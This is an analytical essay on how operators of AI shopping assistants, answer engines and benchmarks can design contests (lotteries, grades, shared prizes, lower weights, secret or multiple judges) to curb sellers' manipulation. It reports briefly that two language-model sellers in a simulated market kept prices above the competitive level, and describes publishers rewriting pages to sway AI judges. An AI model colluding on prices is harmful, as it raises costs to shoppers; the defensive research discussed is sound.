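Companies may increasingly leave these decisions to AI agents, which may not share people's habits. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, and found no published comparison for Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. In a game that rewards guessing how far ahead others will think, models' choices were closer to the equilibrium than people's. In a bargaining game, models with stronger reasoning played closer to the theory and less like people. Teo argues that models can reproduce textbook solutions from their training data. If so, an agent might spend the amount theory predicts in a textbook contest but behave less predictably in a real market.

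*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest between people and language models in the Colonel Blotto game, in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields. The people did better. The game tests how well players allocate resources, but it can't reveal overspending because the total is fixed.

Agents might also spend less than theory predicts. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents maximized their joint payoff instead of playing the equilibrium when they were instructed to maximize their returns over several rounds and told that one player's gain need not be another's loss. Contests with costly effort are not zero-sum either, so similar instructions could lead AI sellers to save money by holding back. The results depended on the prompt and the model, as did the sellers' restraint in the software-tool market.

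Restraint by AI sellers could also hurt buyers. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports that, in a simulated market, a language model gradually learned to play the equilibrium against a rival that always played it. When two language models faced each other, prices rose above the competitive level and stayed there. Sellers that learned to hold back on both manipulation and price competition would waste less on rewriting but charge shoppers more. The higher prices would partly be a transfer from shoppers to sellers, but they would also drive some buyers away and make winning the recommendation more valuable.

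## Changing how prizes are awarded

The operator of an assistant can reduce sellers' spending without changing how the assistant scores products, by making a small lead in score worth less. It can add noise to the assistant's choice, draw lots among high scorers, sort products into a few broad grades or recommend more than one product. These methods sometimes leave shoppers with a worse product.

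### When a contest is worth holding

The extreme option is to ignore the evidence and hold no contest at all. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* compares this with a contest in a job market, where workers pay to prove their ability and employers then decide how much to invest in each hire. A better worker produces more from the same investment, so employers gain by knowing who is better. Competition among employers pushes up wages until workers receive the whole gain. The contest is better than treating everyone as average if

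σ/(β + σ) > (E[θ])^β / E[θ^β]

where θ is ability, E is the average over all workers, σ is the cost advantage of better workers, and β, which is above 1 here, measures how steeply wages rise with perceived ability. The left side is one minus the waste ratio, the share of the value that remains after workers have paid for their signals. The right side is the share that employers could produce with no information about individuals.

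If β = 2 and σ = 1, a third of the value remains after signaling. With abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, treating everyone as average produces 75% of the value, so the contest is not worth holding. The contest would be worth holding if the standard deviation of ability were more than 1.4 times the average, which requires a few workers to be far better than the rest.

In the headphone market, the prize goes to the seller while the benefit of a good choice goes to shoppers, so the two need separate values. Suppose ten sellers have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let Q be what the difference between the worst and best possible headphones is worth to all buyers together. The best of ten pairs has an average quality of 10/11, or 0.91, and a random pair 0.5. Picking the best therefore gains buyers 0.41Q. With a waste ratio of 0.9, it costs the sellers 0.9V, so it beats a pure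 lottery only if

Q > 2.2V

With ten sellers, a $1 million prize and 50,000 buyers, the best possible pair would have to be worth at least $44 more to each buyer than the worst. With N sellers, the total difference across all buyers would have to be at least 2(N + 1)/N times the prize. That multiple is 3 for two sellers and approaches 2 as the number of sellers grows.

### Shortlists and grades

Between these extremes, the assistant could draw lots among a shortlist of the best sellers. It could also draw two sellers at random before anyone spends anything, and let only those two compete. Or it could use two grades. It would ask for a fixed amount of evidence, chosen so that only sellers with quality above 0.9 find it worth providing, and draw lots among those who provide it. If nobody provided it, the assistant would draw lots among all ten.

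The table applies Frankel and Kartik's cost formula to each rule, with σ = 1. The last column gives the value of Q, as a multiple of the prize, above which the rule beats a pure lottery.

| Rule | Sellers' total spending | Average quality of the winner | Beats a pure lottery if Q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 90% of V | 0.91 | 2.2V |
| Lottery between the top two | 84% of V | 0.86 | 2.3V |
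| Lottery among the top five | 65% of V | 0.73 | 2.8V |
| Draw two at random, then pick the better one | 50% of V | 0.67 | 3.0V |
| Two grades, divided at a quality of 0.9 | 58% of V | 0.78 | 2.1V |
| Pure lottery | 0 | 0.50 | – |

Shortlists do poorly here because whenever quality is valuable enough to justify one, picking the best is better still. A shortlist of five leads sellers of middling quality to spend heavily on getting onto it, while those at the very top save the most. The two grades cost sellers less than the shortlist of five and also select better headphones, because on average only one seller in ten tries for the top grade. The two grades beat both a pure lottery and picking the best if Q is between about 2.1 and 2.4 times the prize.

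That range is narrow, and an operator would need to know a lot about its sellers to place the boundary correctly. But the comparison suggests that a coarse grading system should have a demanding top grade, which few sellers try for, rather than a pass mark in the middle of the field.

### Adding noise

Noise lowers the evaluator's decisiveness, r in the Tullock contest. When sellers are equally good, this reduces their spending without making shoppers worse off. But suppose one of two sellers has better headphones and pays a quarter as much as the other per unit of effort. If the operator lowers r from 1 to 0.5, total spending on a $1 million prize falls from $320,000 to $222,000, but the chance that the worse headphones win rises from 20% to 33%. The change is worthwhile only if the difference in quality is worth less than about $733,000 to buyers, or $15 each. Noise is therefore most useful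 when the products are hard to tell apart anyway.

A cruder method is to pick the winner at random a fixed share of the time. If the assistant picks at random for 30% of its recommendations, a seller gains 30% less from a higher score. In the signaling tournament, spending then falls by 30%, and so does the gain in quality over a pure lottery. The mixture is therefore always worse than one of the two rules it combines.

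Sellers also need to know about the added randomness. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) point out that applicants who underestimate the role of luck put too much effort into their applications. An operator that adds randomness but advertises its assistant as a precise judge of quality may lose much of the saving.

An evaluator can also add noise by switching between sets of rules. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study a pass-or-fail evaluator that picks one of several classifiers at random for each decision. Applicants know the classifiers and the odds but not which one they will face. The best mixture is at least as accurate as the best single classifier, because the operator could give that classifier all the weight.

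Suppose a pass is worth $100 to a seller, and the seller faces one of two equally likely classifiers, each of which needs its own trick. A trick that works on only one classifier is worth $50, so sellers stop buying tricks that cost between $50 and $100. If tricks cost less than $50, sellers buy both, and if they cost more than $100, sellers would not have bought any even with a single classifier. Geary and Gouk found the same pattern with decision trees on three datasets. Mixtures of two trees beat the best single tree only when gaming costs were intermediate, and adding more trees helped little.

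*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) examines an evaluator that learns its rules from one applicant after another. The evaluator does better if, before each applicant responds, it reveals which classifier it has randomly drawn. If a perfect classifier exists, randomization does not improve the basic limit on mistakes in a long enough sequence. The difference arises partly because these applicants can make certain changes for free, so halving their chance of success does not deter them. Cheap AI rewriting tools bring sellers closer to being able to make changes for free.

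### Lotteries that make inflation unprofitable

In Frankel and Kartik's model, even the best seller has to pay to prove anything. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, assume instead that the evaluator would see true quality if nobody interfered. A seller with quality θ can show it for free, but inflating its signal to s costs

η(s − θ)

where η is the cost of each unit of inflation. The evaluator cares about both the quality of the winner and the contestants' profits. Li and Qiu prove that its best rule divides the range of qualities into three kinds of interval:

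- In a *no-tension* interval, the evaluator ranks strictly by signal and nobody inflates, because a slightly higher signal adds less to the expected winnings than it costs to fake.
- In a *no-effort* interval, strict ranking would cause inflation, so the evaluator uses a lottery. Better sellers still have better odds, but the odds rise slowly enough that inflation doesn't pay.
- In an *efficient* interval, the evaluator ranks strictly and accepts the inflation that follows.

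Partly reducing inflation is never the best choice. Where sellers still inflate their signals, their profits depend on the cost of inflation and on what slightly worse sellers earn, not on how steeply their own odds of winning rise. A mild lottery would therefore make the selection worse without saving the sellers anything.

Suppose ten sellers with evenly spread qualities compete for $1 million, and faking each hundredth of a point of quality costs $10,000. If the evaluator always picks the highest signal, sellers with a quality below 0.76 are honest and the rest inflate their signals. A seller with the highest possible quality spends $675,000, and total spending averages $445,000.

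The evaluator could stop all inflation by starting a lottery at a quality of about 0.56. Above that point, each extra hundredth would raise a seller's chance of winning by one percentage point, averaged over its possible rivals. That increase is worth $10,000, the same as the cost of faking the extra hundredth. The best possible seller would win about 45% of the time. The winner's average quality would fall from 0.91 to 0.85, so the lottery is better than strict ranking unless Q is more than about 7.5 times the prize. If quality mattered more, the evaluator could use the lottery over a narrower range.

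If an AI tool halved the cost of inflation, sellers facing the same odds would be tempted to cheat again. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to make the odds rise half as fast, which would lower the winner's average quality to 0.79. Cheaper manipulation would then hurt shoppers by making selection worse, even though sellers would spend nothing on it.

The lottery is more attractive when there are more sellers. With a hundred sellers, strict ranking leads them to spend 84% of the prize, and the winner's quality averages 0.99. Under a lottery that prevents all inflation, the winner's quality still averages 0.95, because the top few sellers are almost equally good. The lottery is better unless Q is more than about 23 times the prize.

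Li and Qiu prove that this advantage never disappears, however large the field becomes, even though their best rule increasingly resembles strict ranking. As the field grows, the no-tension interval comes to cover almost every possible quality, and the lottery affects only a small range at the top. But the likely winner is often in that range, and strict ranking would make it spend heavily to beat rivals who are nearly as good.

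When there are many prizes, competition is fiercest at the cutoff between winning and losing, so the lottery should apply there. A marketplace that shows half of its listings would always show the best and draw lots among those near the middle of the ranking. Sellers slightly above the lottery range also gain, since they no longer have to outspend those just below them.

These results assume that inflation is equally hard for every seller. Li and Qiu leave open whether lotteries remain the best choice when some contestants are better at misrepresentation than others. The evaluator also has to know how hard inflation is, which may change whenever a new AI model comes out.

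### Lotteries for research grants

Research funders have tried lotteries for similar reasons. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, scientists give up research time to write proposals, which a funder then ranks. Strong proposals are easier to write for better projects. In a partial lottery, the funder decides which proposals qualify, then draws the winners from those.

Their main result is that the net gain to science per grant depends on the share of proposals that qualify, not on the number of grants. If the funder halves the number of grants but keeps the same proposals in the lottery, qualifying is worth half as much, so scientists spend half as much time trying to qualify. In an ordinary competition, fewer grants mean a higher bar and more waste per grant.

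For example, suppose project values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reviewers rank proposals perfectly, and doubling a project's value halves the effort needed to write an equally strong proposal. If the top tenth of projects win grants, the average funded project is worth 0.95, but scientists give up research worth 0.85 for each grant. If the funder instead picks the same number of winners at random from the top half, the average funded project is worth 0.75, and scientists give up research worth 0.35 for each grant. The net gain per grant rises from 0.10 to 0.40.

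It rises further, to 0.52, if the funder excludes only the worst tenth, compared with 0.50 for a pure lottery. Weeding out very poor projects takes little effort because the applicants proposing them have little to gain and would find strong proposals hard to write. A lottery with several tiers and better odds in the higher ones gives results between those of a one-tier lottery and a competition.

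If scientists also want grants for promotion or prestige, they spend more time on proposals without improving the research, so the net gain is smaller. When there are few grants, the program can then do science more harm than good. A seller's profit from a recommendation has the same effect, because it increases spending without improving the headphones.

Shortening the application may not reduce the effort applicants put into it. In 2014 an Australian medical research funder halved the length of its application, and researchers spent more time on proposals. Gross and Bergstrom treat this as an anecdote, but it fits their prediction that effort depends on the value and number of grants, not the format. By the same logic, limiting the length of product descriptions might not reduce what sellers spend on writing them.

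Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, describe a German foundation that held a lottery before peer review. It received 6,033 short expressions of interest in 2024, drew 500 applicants at random and invited them to write full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152 projects. The researchers estimated that applying, reviewing and administration cost €4.2 million in total, 68% less than the €13.1 million they estimated for ordinary peer review.

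Most of this saving came from thousands of people not having to write proposals, rather than from each proposal taking less work. The estimate relies on people's own reports of the hours they spent and what they would have done without a lottery. Applicants expected the lottery to fund worse projects, but reviewers said the proposals were about as good as the reviewers had expected. Their judgment is weaker evidence than a comparison of the research that each method produces.

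For the British Academy's small research grants, assessors first check which proposals meet a quality threshold, and a lottery then chooses among those that do. The aims included simplicity, transparency and less work for assessors.

A threshold followed by a lottery does not necessarily save applicants any work. Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, proves that this design can maximize total effort when performance is measured accurately enough. Suppose one in ten identical applicants will win a prize worth $1 million. If meeting the threshold costs just under $100,000, all of them will do it for a 10% chance of winning, and together they will spend almost the full value of the prizes. In a contest for the top places, some applicants would do very little. A lottery therefore reduces waste only if the threshold is low enough to leave qualifiers a profit on average, or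 high enough that few applicants try to reach it.

### Whether sharing the prize reduces spending

An assistant could divide its recommendations among several sellers instead of choosing one winner by lottery. Whether this reduces spending depends on how evenly matched the sellers are and what they know about one another.

Equally strong sellers who know one another's strength gain nothing from most ways of sharing the prize. Barut and Kovenock proved this for the all-pay auction in *The symmetric multiple prize all-pay auction with complete information* (1998). A seller that spends nothing comes last and receives the smallest prize. In equilibrium, no other budget gives it a higher expected profit, so each seller's average profit equals the smallest prize.

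If ten sellers compete for one $1 million prize, their total spending averages $1 million. Splitting the money into two $500,000 prizes doesn't change that average, because the other eight sellers still get nothing. If the assistant instead guarantees each seller $50,000 worth of exposure and gives the remaining $500,000 to the winner, total spending falls to $500,000, because nobody has to compete for the guaranteed share.

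When sellers know only their own quality, by contrast, a strong seller keeps some profit. It keeps more with two prizes because it only has to beat its second-best rival to win one. Splitting the $1 million into two equal prizes therefore reduces the ten sellers' total spending from $900,000 to $844,000, as does a lottery between the top two.

Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The optimal allocation of prizes in contests*, prove more generally that when contestants know only their own ability, a single prize produces the most effort if each additional unit of effort is no harder than the last. They had in mind organizers who want more effort, such as employers. Under the same conditions, an operator that wants less effort spent on manipulation can split the prize among several contestants.

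The outcome depends on whether the marginal loser is weaker than the winners, which can also be true when all the rivals know each other's strength. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* considers rivals who are known to be unequal, and in that case the winners with the highest values keep a profit. Suppose winning is worth $1 million to seller A, $600,000 to B and $300,000 to C. With one prize, A keeps $400,000, as before. If two sellers win and each prize is worth half as much, the rival to beat is C. A then keeps $350,000 and B $150,000, so their combined profit rises to $500,000.

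Sharing the prize can also increase manipulation. *Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) shows that when contestants are equal and each unit of effort costs more than the last, more equal prizes lead to more effort. In an all-pay auction among equal, fully informed sellers, sharing the prize leaves total spending unchanged, but sellers choose moderate budgets more often and very large or very small ones less often. If each unit of manipulation costs more than the last, the same total spending buys more manipulation when it is split into moderate budgets, so shoppers could end up with more heavily manipulated listings.

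Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, find that a single prize produces the most effort when extreme luck is rare. Sharing the prize money produces more effort when extreme luck is common, as with creative products that occasionally become huge hits, because first place then depends mostly on luck but effort can still keep a contestant out of last place. Sisak's (2009) survey *Multiple-Prize Contests* concludes that a first prize always encourages effort, while the effects of second and later prizes are ambiguous.

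Sharing a shopping assistant's recommendations among several sellers is most likely to reduce the sellers' spending if they differ in quality and cannot observe one another closely. How much this harms shoppers depends on how they use the extra recommendations. Someone who compares five suggestions may still buy the best pair, but an agent that spreads its purchases across all five will buy some worse ones.

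### Sharing citations in AI answers

An AI answer engine can easily split its prize by citing several sources. Dekel and colleagues compare three rules for dividing the credit, using a model that penalizes publishers for moving away from their original text.

The winner-takes-all rule gives all the credit to the page closest in meaning to the answer. The softmax rule gives each page a share that shrinks smoothly with its distance from the answer. Under the linear rule, page i's share is

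1/n + m × (average distance of the other pages − distance of page i)

where n is the number of publishers and m, which can be at most 1/n, sets how much closeness matters. Distances run from 0 to 1, so no page can receive more than 2/n of the credit, or 40% with five publishers.

With winner-takes-all, a tiny change can move all the credit from one publisher to another, so some of these games have no stable set of pages, just as the all-pay auction has no stable budgets. The softmax rule can also lead to endless rewriting if it reacts sharply enough to distance. The linear rule guarantees that rewriting eventually stops if the engine uses every publisher's page to write its answer. The guarantee doesn't hold if the engine retrieves only a few pages, because a small rewrite can then move a page in or out of that group.

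The researchers also simulated five publishers who took turns making any change that raised their own payoff, for up to 1,000 rounds. When the engine used all five pages, rewriting almost never stopped under winner-takes-all and always stopped under the other two rules. The softmax rule stopped it faster and left publishers better off than the linear rule, although only the linear rule is guaranteed to stop it. The softmax was gentle, and the closest possible page could also get only about 40% of the credit under it.

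Publishers did much worse under winner-takes-all, but users usually did better. The cited pages were closer to the answer, and the answers were generally closer to the question. But when the engine wrote its answers entirely from the five pages, without its own estimate of what the user wanted, winner-takes-all produced less relevant answers than the other rules.

The best rule therefore depends on whose welfare the operator values. Winner-takes-all was generally best when publishers' welfare counted for little, softmax when it counted for a lot, and the linear rule when the weights were more balanced. A stable rule doesn't necessarily maximize welfare, since publishers can settle on pages that are expensive for them or less useful to readers.

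The simulation probably understates the harm from instability. A publisher's penalty depends on how far its page is from the original, not on the number of rewrites, so changing a page 200 times can carry no greater penalty than changing it once. Real publishers pay for each round of work, though less as AI takes over the writing. The simulation also represents pages as points in a two-dimensional space and measures only relevance, so it can't show whether constant rewriting makes pages less accurate.

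## Changing what is scored and what contestants know

An operator can also keep recommending whatever scores highest but change what goes into the score or how much sellers know about it. It can put less weight on whatever is easy to manipulate, give credit for facts it can check, keep its criteria secret, or use several AI judges instead of one.

### Less weight on what sellers can manipulate

Suppose an assistant uses past data to predict how good headphones are from their average rating. Once sellers know that the rating matters, they manipulate it, and the old prediction stops working. The operator can refit its formula to new data until the weight on the rating stops changing, but Frankel and Kartik (2019) prove in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that this weight is still too high.

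In their model, a seller's score on the measure is

x = η + mβγ

where η is the score without manipulation, γ is the seller's skill at gaming, m is how easy the measure is to manipulate, and β is the weight that the evaluator gives it. The evaluator wants its rating of each seller to match η. If m is 1, and η and γ are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, the average squared error of the ratings is

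(1 − β)² + β⁴

The term (1 − β)² comes from ignoring real differences between sellers, and β⁴ comes from differences in their skill at gaming. A weight of 1 would be right if nobody manipulated the measure, but here it gives an error of 1, as bad as ignoring the measure. Refitting leads to a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32, while the best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

At 0.68, the formula already fits the current data as well as it can, so a slightly lower weight barely worsens the fit. But the lower weight gives sellers less reason to manipulate, which makes the data more informative. The operator then has to keep the weight below the value that best fits the new data. At a weight of 0.59, refitting to the less manipulated data would give 0.74, and an operator that kept refitting would end up back at 0.68.

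*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to several measures. Suppose the assistant uses return rates, which sellers can't fake, and listing text, which they can. Without manipulation, the two would be equally informative. The table applies Ball's model, with a variance of 1 for quality and for the error in each measure, and a variance of 25 for sellers' skill at gaming text. It assumes that the assistant subtracts the average amount of manipulation. The last column shows sellers' spending on manipulation relative to the first row.

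| How the assistant sets the weights | Weight on return rates | Weight on text | Variation in quality missed | Spending on manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits data from before any manipulation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 64% | 100% |
| Refits until the weights settle | 0.40 | 0.20 | 40% | 36% |
| Commits to the most accurate weights | 0.42 | 0.17 | 39% | 26% |
| Lowers the weight on text further | 0.45 | 0.10 | 42% | 9% |
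| Ignores the text | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

Committing hardly improves accuracy in this example, but it cuts spending by more than a quarter compared with refitting. Lowering the weight on text to 0.10 cuts the remaining spending by about two-thirds and makes the ratings slightly worse. Frankel and Kartik likewise note that an evaluator that cares about the cost of manipulation should set the weight below the most accurate one.

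In both papers, each seller receives a rating rather than competing for one prize. In a contest, the effect of reducing the weight on manipulated features depends on the evaluator's rule. In the earlier example of an AI tool that made manipulation twice as productive, each of ten sellers spent $36,000 on manipulation and $9,000 on improvement under the ratio rule. Halving the weight on manipulated features would bring both amounts back to $22,500, so each seller would spend the same total but more of it on improvement. Under the softmax rule, the same change would cut each seller's manipulation spending from $32,400 to $8,100 and leave improvement spending unchanged.

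An assistant might buy its quality scores from another company. Ball shows that this company can help with the commitment problem by selling only a total score. In the example, the best total weights return rates at 0.43 and text at 0.17. If the assistant had the two separate measures, it would weight return rates at 0.39 and text at 0.22 instead. It can't recover the measures from the total, so it does best to use the score as it is.

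These results depend on sellers differing in their skill at gaming. If every seller added ten points, the evaluator could subtract ten from each and lose no information. If accuracy were the only goal, there would then be no reason to lower the weight, and sellers would keep spending resources on points that changed nothing. Frankel and Kartik also find an exception when worse sellers game more, as may happen with fake reviews. Manipulation then narrows the gap in scores between good and bad products, and if the measure is hard enough to manipulate, the best weight is higher than it would be without manipulation.

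### Choosing what a benchmark rewards

A benchmark's designer can also choose weights with developers' reactions in mind. For a benchmark with a single test, Haupt and colleagues find that the best weight is

v = w · x/(x + rs)

where w is the value to society of an extra point, x is how much the score rises for a given incentive, s is the variance of the noise in the score, and r is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. Without noise, the weight equals the value. If rs is as large as x, the weight is half the value, because a larger reward would expose the developer to too much luck.

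When an evaluator combines several tests, it can be right to give a high weight to one that measures something nobody values. Suppose the same training improves a model's scores on a realistic coding task, which users care about, and on a short quiz, which they don't. If w for the task, x and r are all 1, and the noise variance is 1 for the task and 0.25 for the quiz, the formula gives the task a weight of 0.17 and the quiz 0.67. The quiz gets more weight because it is the more reliable sign that the developer did the training. This weighting stops working once developers find a way to raise the quiz score without also raising the task score.

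Haupt and colleagues also consider two identical developers who compete for first place. Both pay for training, but users get only the winner's model. The formula is the same except that each skill counts for half its value. Suppose a point of ability is worth $100 million to users, and building *a* points costs a developer $50 million times *a*². A single developer that received the full value of each point would build one point, for a net gain of $50 million. If two developers each built one point, they would spend $100 million to give users $100 million of value, for a net gain of zero. With half the incentive, each builds half a point. Together they spend $25 million to give users $50 million of value, for a net gain of $25 million.

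The benchmark's designer can create that weaker incentive only by changing the relative weights of the skills. Halving every weight would shrink leads and noise equally, leaving each developer's chance of winning unchanged. The formula implies that when first place is worth too much, the benchmark should give more weight to skills that are noisy to measure or expensive to improve, because this weakens developers' incentive to compete.

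Haupt and colleagues estimated the cost of improving a model's answers to thousands of standard test questions. For half of the questions, the cheapest method was fine-tuning on example answers, at a median cost of $8,500 for a given improvement. For 14%, it was more pretraining (general training on large amounts of text), at a median cost of $250,000. A benchmark that weights all questions equally therefore steers developers toward what fine-tuning can fix. These figures come from small models and don't show whether fine-tuning builds a useful skill or only prepares the model for the test. The researchers based the value of each question on surveys of what workers want from AI, which leave out other people who benefit.

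Scoring models by win rate on a leaderboard can lead developers to make them more alike, which leaves users worse off. Donahue and Raghavan (2026) show this in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* for users who can choose a different model for each task but sometimes choose badly.

For example, suppose a rival scores 3 out of 10 on both coding and writing. A developer could build a generalist that scores 4 on both, or a specialist that scores 10 on coding and 2 on writing. Win rate favors the generalist, which wins every comparison, while the specialist wins half. But a user who picks the better of the two models for each task gets an average score of 6.5 if the developer builds the specialist, and only 4 if it builds the generalist.

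Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate that gives more credit for better answers, and prove that it encourages specialization and benefits users. If each win counted in proportion to the answer's score, the specialist would earn 5 and the generalist 4. But the operator would need a reliable measure of how good each answer is, and developers could manipulate that measure too.

### Credit for facts the evaluator can check

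Penalizing signs of manipulation can hurt good pages that share them. Honest headphone makers and manipulators may both use neat lists of features, for instance. Xu and colleagues analyze this problem for citations in AI answers. In their model, the best strength for the penalty is

α = (B − Kρ)/D

or zero if this is negative. Here B is the benefit of demoting manipulated pages, ρ is the correlation between quality and signs of manipulation, K measures the harm from demoting good pages, and D measures how quickly the case for a stronger penalty weakens as the penalty grows. If B = 1, K = 2 and D = 2, the best penalty is 0.5 when quality and manipulation are unrelated. It falls to 0.25 at a correlation of 0.25, and to zero at 0.5. A platform that relies on penalties alone then leaves manipulation unpunished and gives publishers no new reason to improve.

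Xu and colleagues add a reward for rewrites that make facts from the original page easier to find. The platform compares the old and new versions and lowers the page's suspicion score for each such fact, up to a limit. In their example of a page about earbuds, the rewrite earns credit for bringing out the eight-hour battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight, but not for calling the product "industry-leading". The platform then puts less suspicious pages earlier in the language model's input and warns the model about manipulation, without removing any page.

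They tested the method in simulations with three sets of queries and three language models, in which an AI publisher kept rewriting its pages. Their combined score adds the percentage of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defense removed to the percentage change in those pages' visibility compared with no rewriting. The method beat the strongest of three other defenses in all nine settings, by 2.2 to 24.1 points, and by 12.1 on average.

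The combined score is a poor measure of welfare, though. For product pages with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the results imply that rewriting raised visibility by 2% with the defense and would have raised it by 19% without it. This gives a score of about 17 points, but the score would have been 19 if the platform had let the same rewrites through. A high score mainly requires rewrites that would attract many citations if the platform did nothing. Such rewrites might attract citations because they are more informative, but the score doesn't measure informativeness.

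Direct ratings are better evidence, and they show small gains. An AI judge rated the rewritten product pages 0.760 on average under the new method and 0.741 under the next-best defense. The answers written from those pages averaged 0.520 and 0.515, respectively.

The theoretical case for the credit covers only small rewards and assumes that the credited facts are useful to readers and unrelated to manipulation. In the simulations, the facts' correlation with signs of manipulation was between −0.05 and 0.1, so the assumption that they are unrelated to manipulation held approximately.

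The larger limitation is that the platform checks a rewrite only against the original page, not against the headphones. A new page earns no credit because it has no earlier version, and neither does a new fact, such as the result of a durability test that the seller has just paid for. A false claim in the original page can earn credit. The method therefore encourages clearer presentation more than better products. Trusting outside evidence has its own risks. When the researchers let the publisher write a second page to support its made-up claims, the platform missed many of those claims.

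### Keeping the criteria secret

Sellers find it harder to optimize for criteria they can't see. Frankel and Kartik cite a 2018 paper by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on how random reward schemes can reduce gaming and improve effort when people have several tasks. Hiding the criteria can work similarly.

Suppose the assistant will check either the hinge or the battery, and a seller has 100 hours of engineering time. Each feature's score is ten times the square root of the hours spent on it. If the seller knows that the assistant will check the battery, it spends all 100 hours there, so the battery scores 100 and the hinge zero. If the seller knows only that the two checks are equally likely, it does best to spend 50 hours on each feature, and each scores about 71. Shoppers who value both features then get a total of about 141 points instead of 100.

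A leaderboard's operator can stop developers from training on the answers by keeping the test questions private. But developers can still practice on similar questions, as in Chen and colleagues' study of training for the test.

An operator can also change the judge regularly so that tricks stop working. This deters sellers from looking for expensive tricks but increases their spending on cheap ones. Suppose a trick adds $20,000 a month to a seller's winnings and takes $60,000 worth of work to find. If the judge stays the same for a year, the trick earns $240,000. If the judge changes every two months, the trick earns $40,000 and isn't worth finding. But if AI tools cut the cost of finding a trick to $10,000, the seller will find a new one for every judge and spend $60,000 a year, compared with $10,000 if the judge stayed the same.

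Secrets are also hard to keep. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that people may have less incentive to vote dishonestly if they don't know the voting rule, but that organizers often can't guarantee this. A public assistant is especially easy to study. If a rewrite raises a seller's chance of being picked from 10% to 15%, the seller needs about 700 queries for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which costs $14 in total at a cent per query.

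Secrecy makes inside information valuable. Suppose two equal sellers compete for $1 million in the Tullock lottery, and a leak would make one seller's effort four times as productive. That seller's average profit would rise from $250,000 to $640,000, and its rival's would fall to $40,000. Both would therefore have good reason to look for a leak. If both found one, each would again average $250,000, minus what it spent on the search.

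Keeping the scoring criteria secret deprives honest sellers of guidance. A company that doesn't know that repair records count may never publish them, or may spend its money on a feature the assistant ignores. Secrecy can also undermine the lower weights Frankel and Kartik recommend, because sellers cut back on manipulation only if they know it has become less useful.

An operator can avoid some of these problems by announcing what it values and hiding only how it checks. It could say that durability counts without saying which claims it will verify. Some rules may also work well enough when contestants know them. When Xu and colleagues told the AI publisher how their credit for facts worked, the combined score fell but stayed far above the score for a defense based on warnings alone. They attribute this to the rule itself, since the most effective way to exploit it was to add checkable facts.

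### Several evaluators instead of one

Dividing the market among several assistants leaves sellers with less to win from each one, but doesn't necessarily reduce what they spend. Suppose m assistants each control a prize worth V/m. In a Tullock contest, n equal sellers spend r(n − 1)/n of each prize, so their total spending is

m × r(n − 1)/n × V/m = r(n − 1)V/n

which is the same as for a single prize of V. With ten sellers, ten assistants, a total prize of $1 million and r = 1, each seller spends $9,000 on every assistant, and together they again spend $900,000.

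Diversity among assistants can reduce spending when each trick has a fixed cost and works on only one of them. In the headphone lottery, every listing had one free ticket, and a $30,000 rewrite bought a second. If ten assistants each control $100,000 of the prize, a rewrite for one of them adds at most about $8,200 to a seller's expected winnings, so no seller would pay $30,000 for it. The table shows total spending by the ten sellers when a rewrite costs $30,000 and when it costs $3,000.

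| Assistants | Rewrite costs $30,000 | Rewrite costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Ten assistants, and the same rewrite works on all | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Ten assistants, and each needs its own rewrite | $0 | $300,000 |

Ten assistants are no better than one if the same rewrite works on all of them. If each assistant needs its own rewrite, the result depends on the price of a rewrite. At $3,000, every seller pays for ten rewrites instead of one, which multiplies the waste. Cheap AI writing tools therefore weaken the case for having many evaluators.

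The case is stronger under the softmax rule when each extra point costs more than the last. In the earlier example, ten sellers spent $202,500 on one assistant. If there were ten assistants and each needed separate points, the sellers would spend $20,250 in total. If the same points counted with every assistant, they would still spend $202,500.

An operator can get some of this benefit by averaging the scores of several judges, without dividing the prize. Suppose improvement raises the scores from all four judges, but each trick works on only one of them. Under the ratio rule with ten sellers, each seller spends $22,500 on manipulation and $22,500 on improvement when there is one judge, but $9,000 on manipulation and $36,000 on improvement when there are four. If the same trick works on all four judges, averaging doesn't change how much sellers spend on each.

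Competing assistants may also find it harder to keep a low weight on text. If sellers write one listing for ten assistants, an assistant that lowers its own weight hardly changes what they write but makes its own ratings less accurate. Frankel and Kartik similarly argue that a bank would put itself at a disadvantage by not making full use of credit data. In the example with return rates, the weight on text would rise from 0.17 back to 0.20, and sellers would spend 39% more on manipulation. This is less of a problem for an assistant with distinct weaknesses, because sellers' effort to exploit them depends only on that assistant's weights.

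The number of assistants therefore matters less than how much they differ. This is the concern behind research on algorithmic monoculture, the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers. Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument for using many evaluators also depends on the evaluators having different weaknesses.

Competition among developers could make assistants more alike. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Raghavan that found competition often reduces diversity, although stronger competition can partly offset this. Donahue and Raghavan say that win rates add to the pressure toward similarity. Developers who train their assistants for the same leaderboard may also give them the same weaknesses.

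The leaderboard data suggest that the assistants still differ. Raman and colleagues found that Google's and Meta's models had similar relative strengths, doing better in creative writing and worse in coding and math, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models belonged to a different group. An operator that wants a varied panel of judges might start by choosing from both groups. But the same trick can work on models with different strengths, so the operator would need to test whether a rewrite that fools one judge also fools the others.

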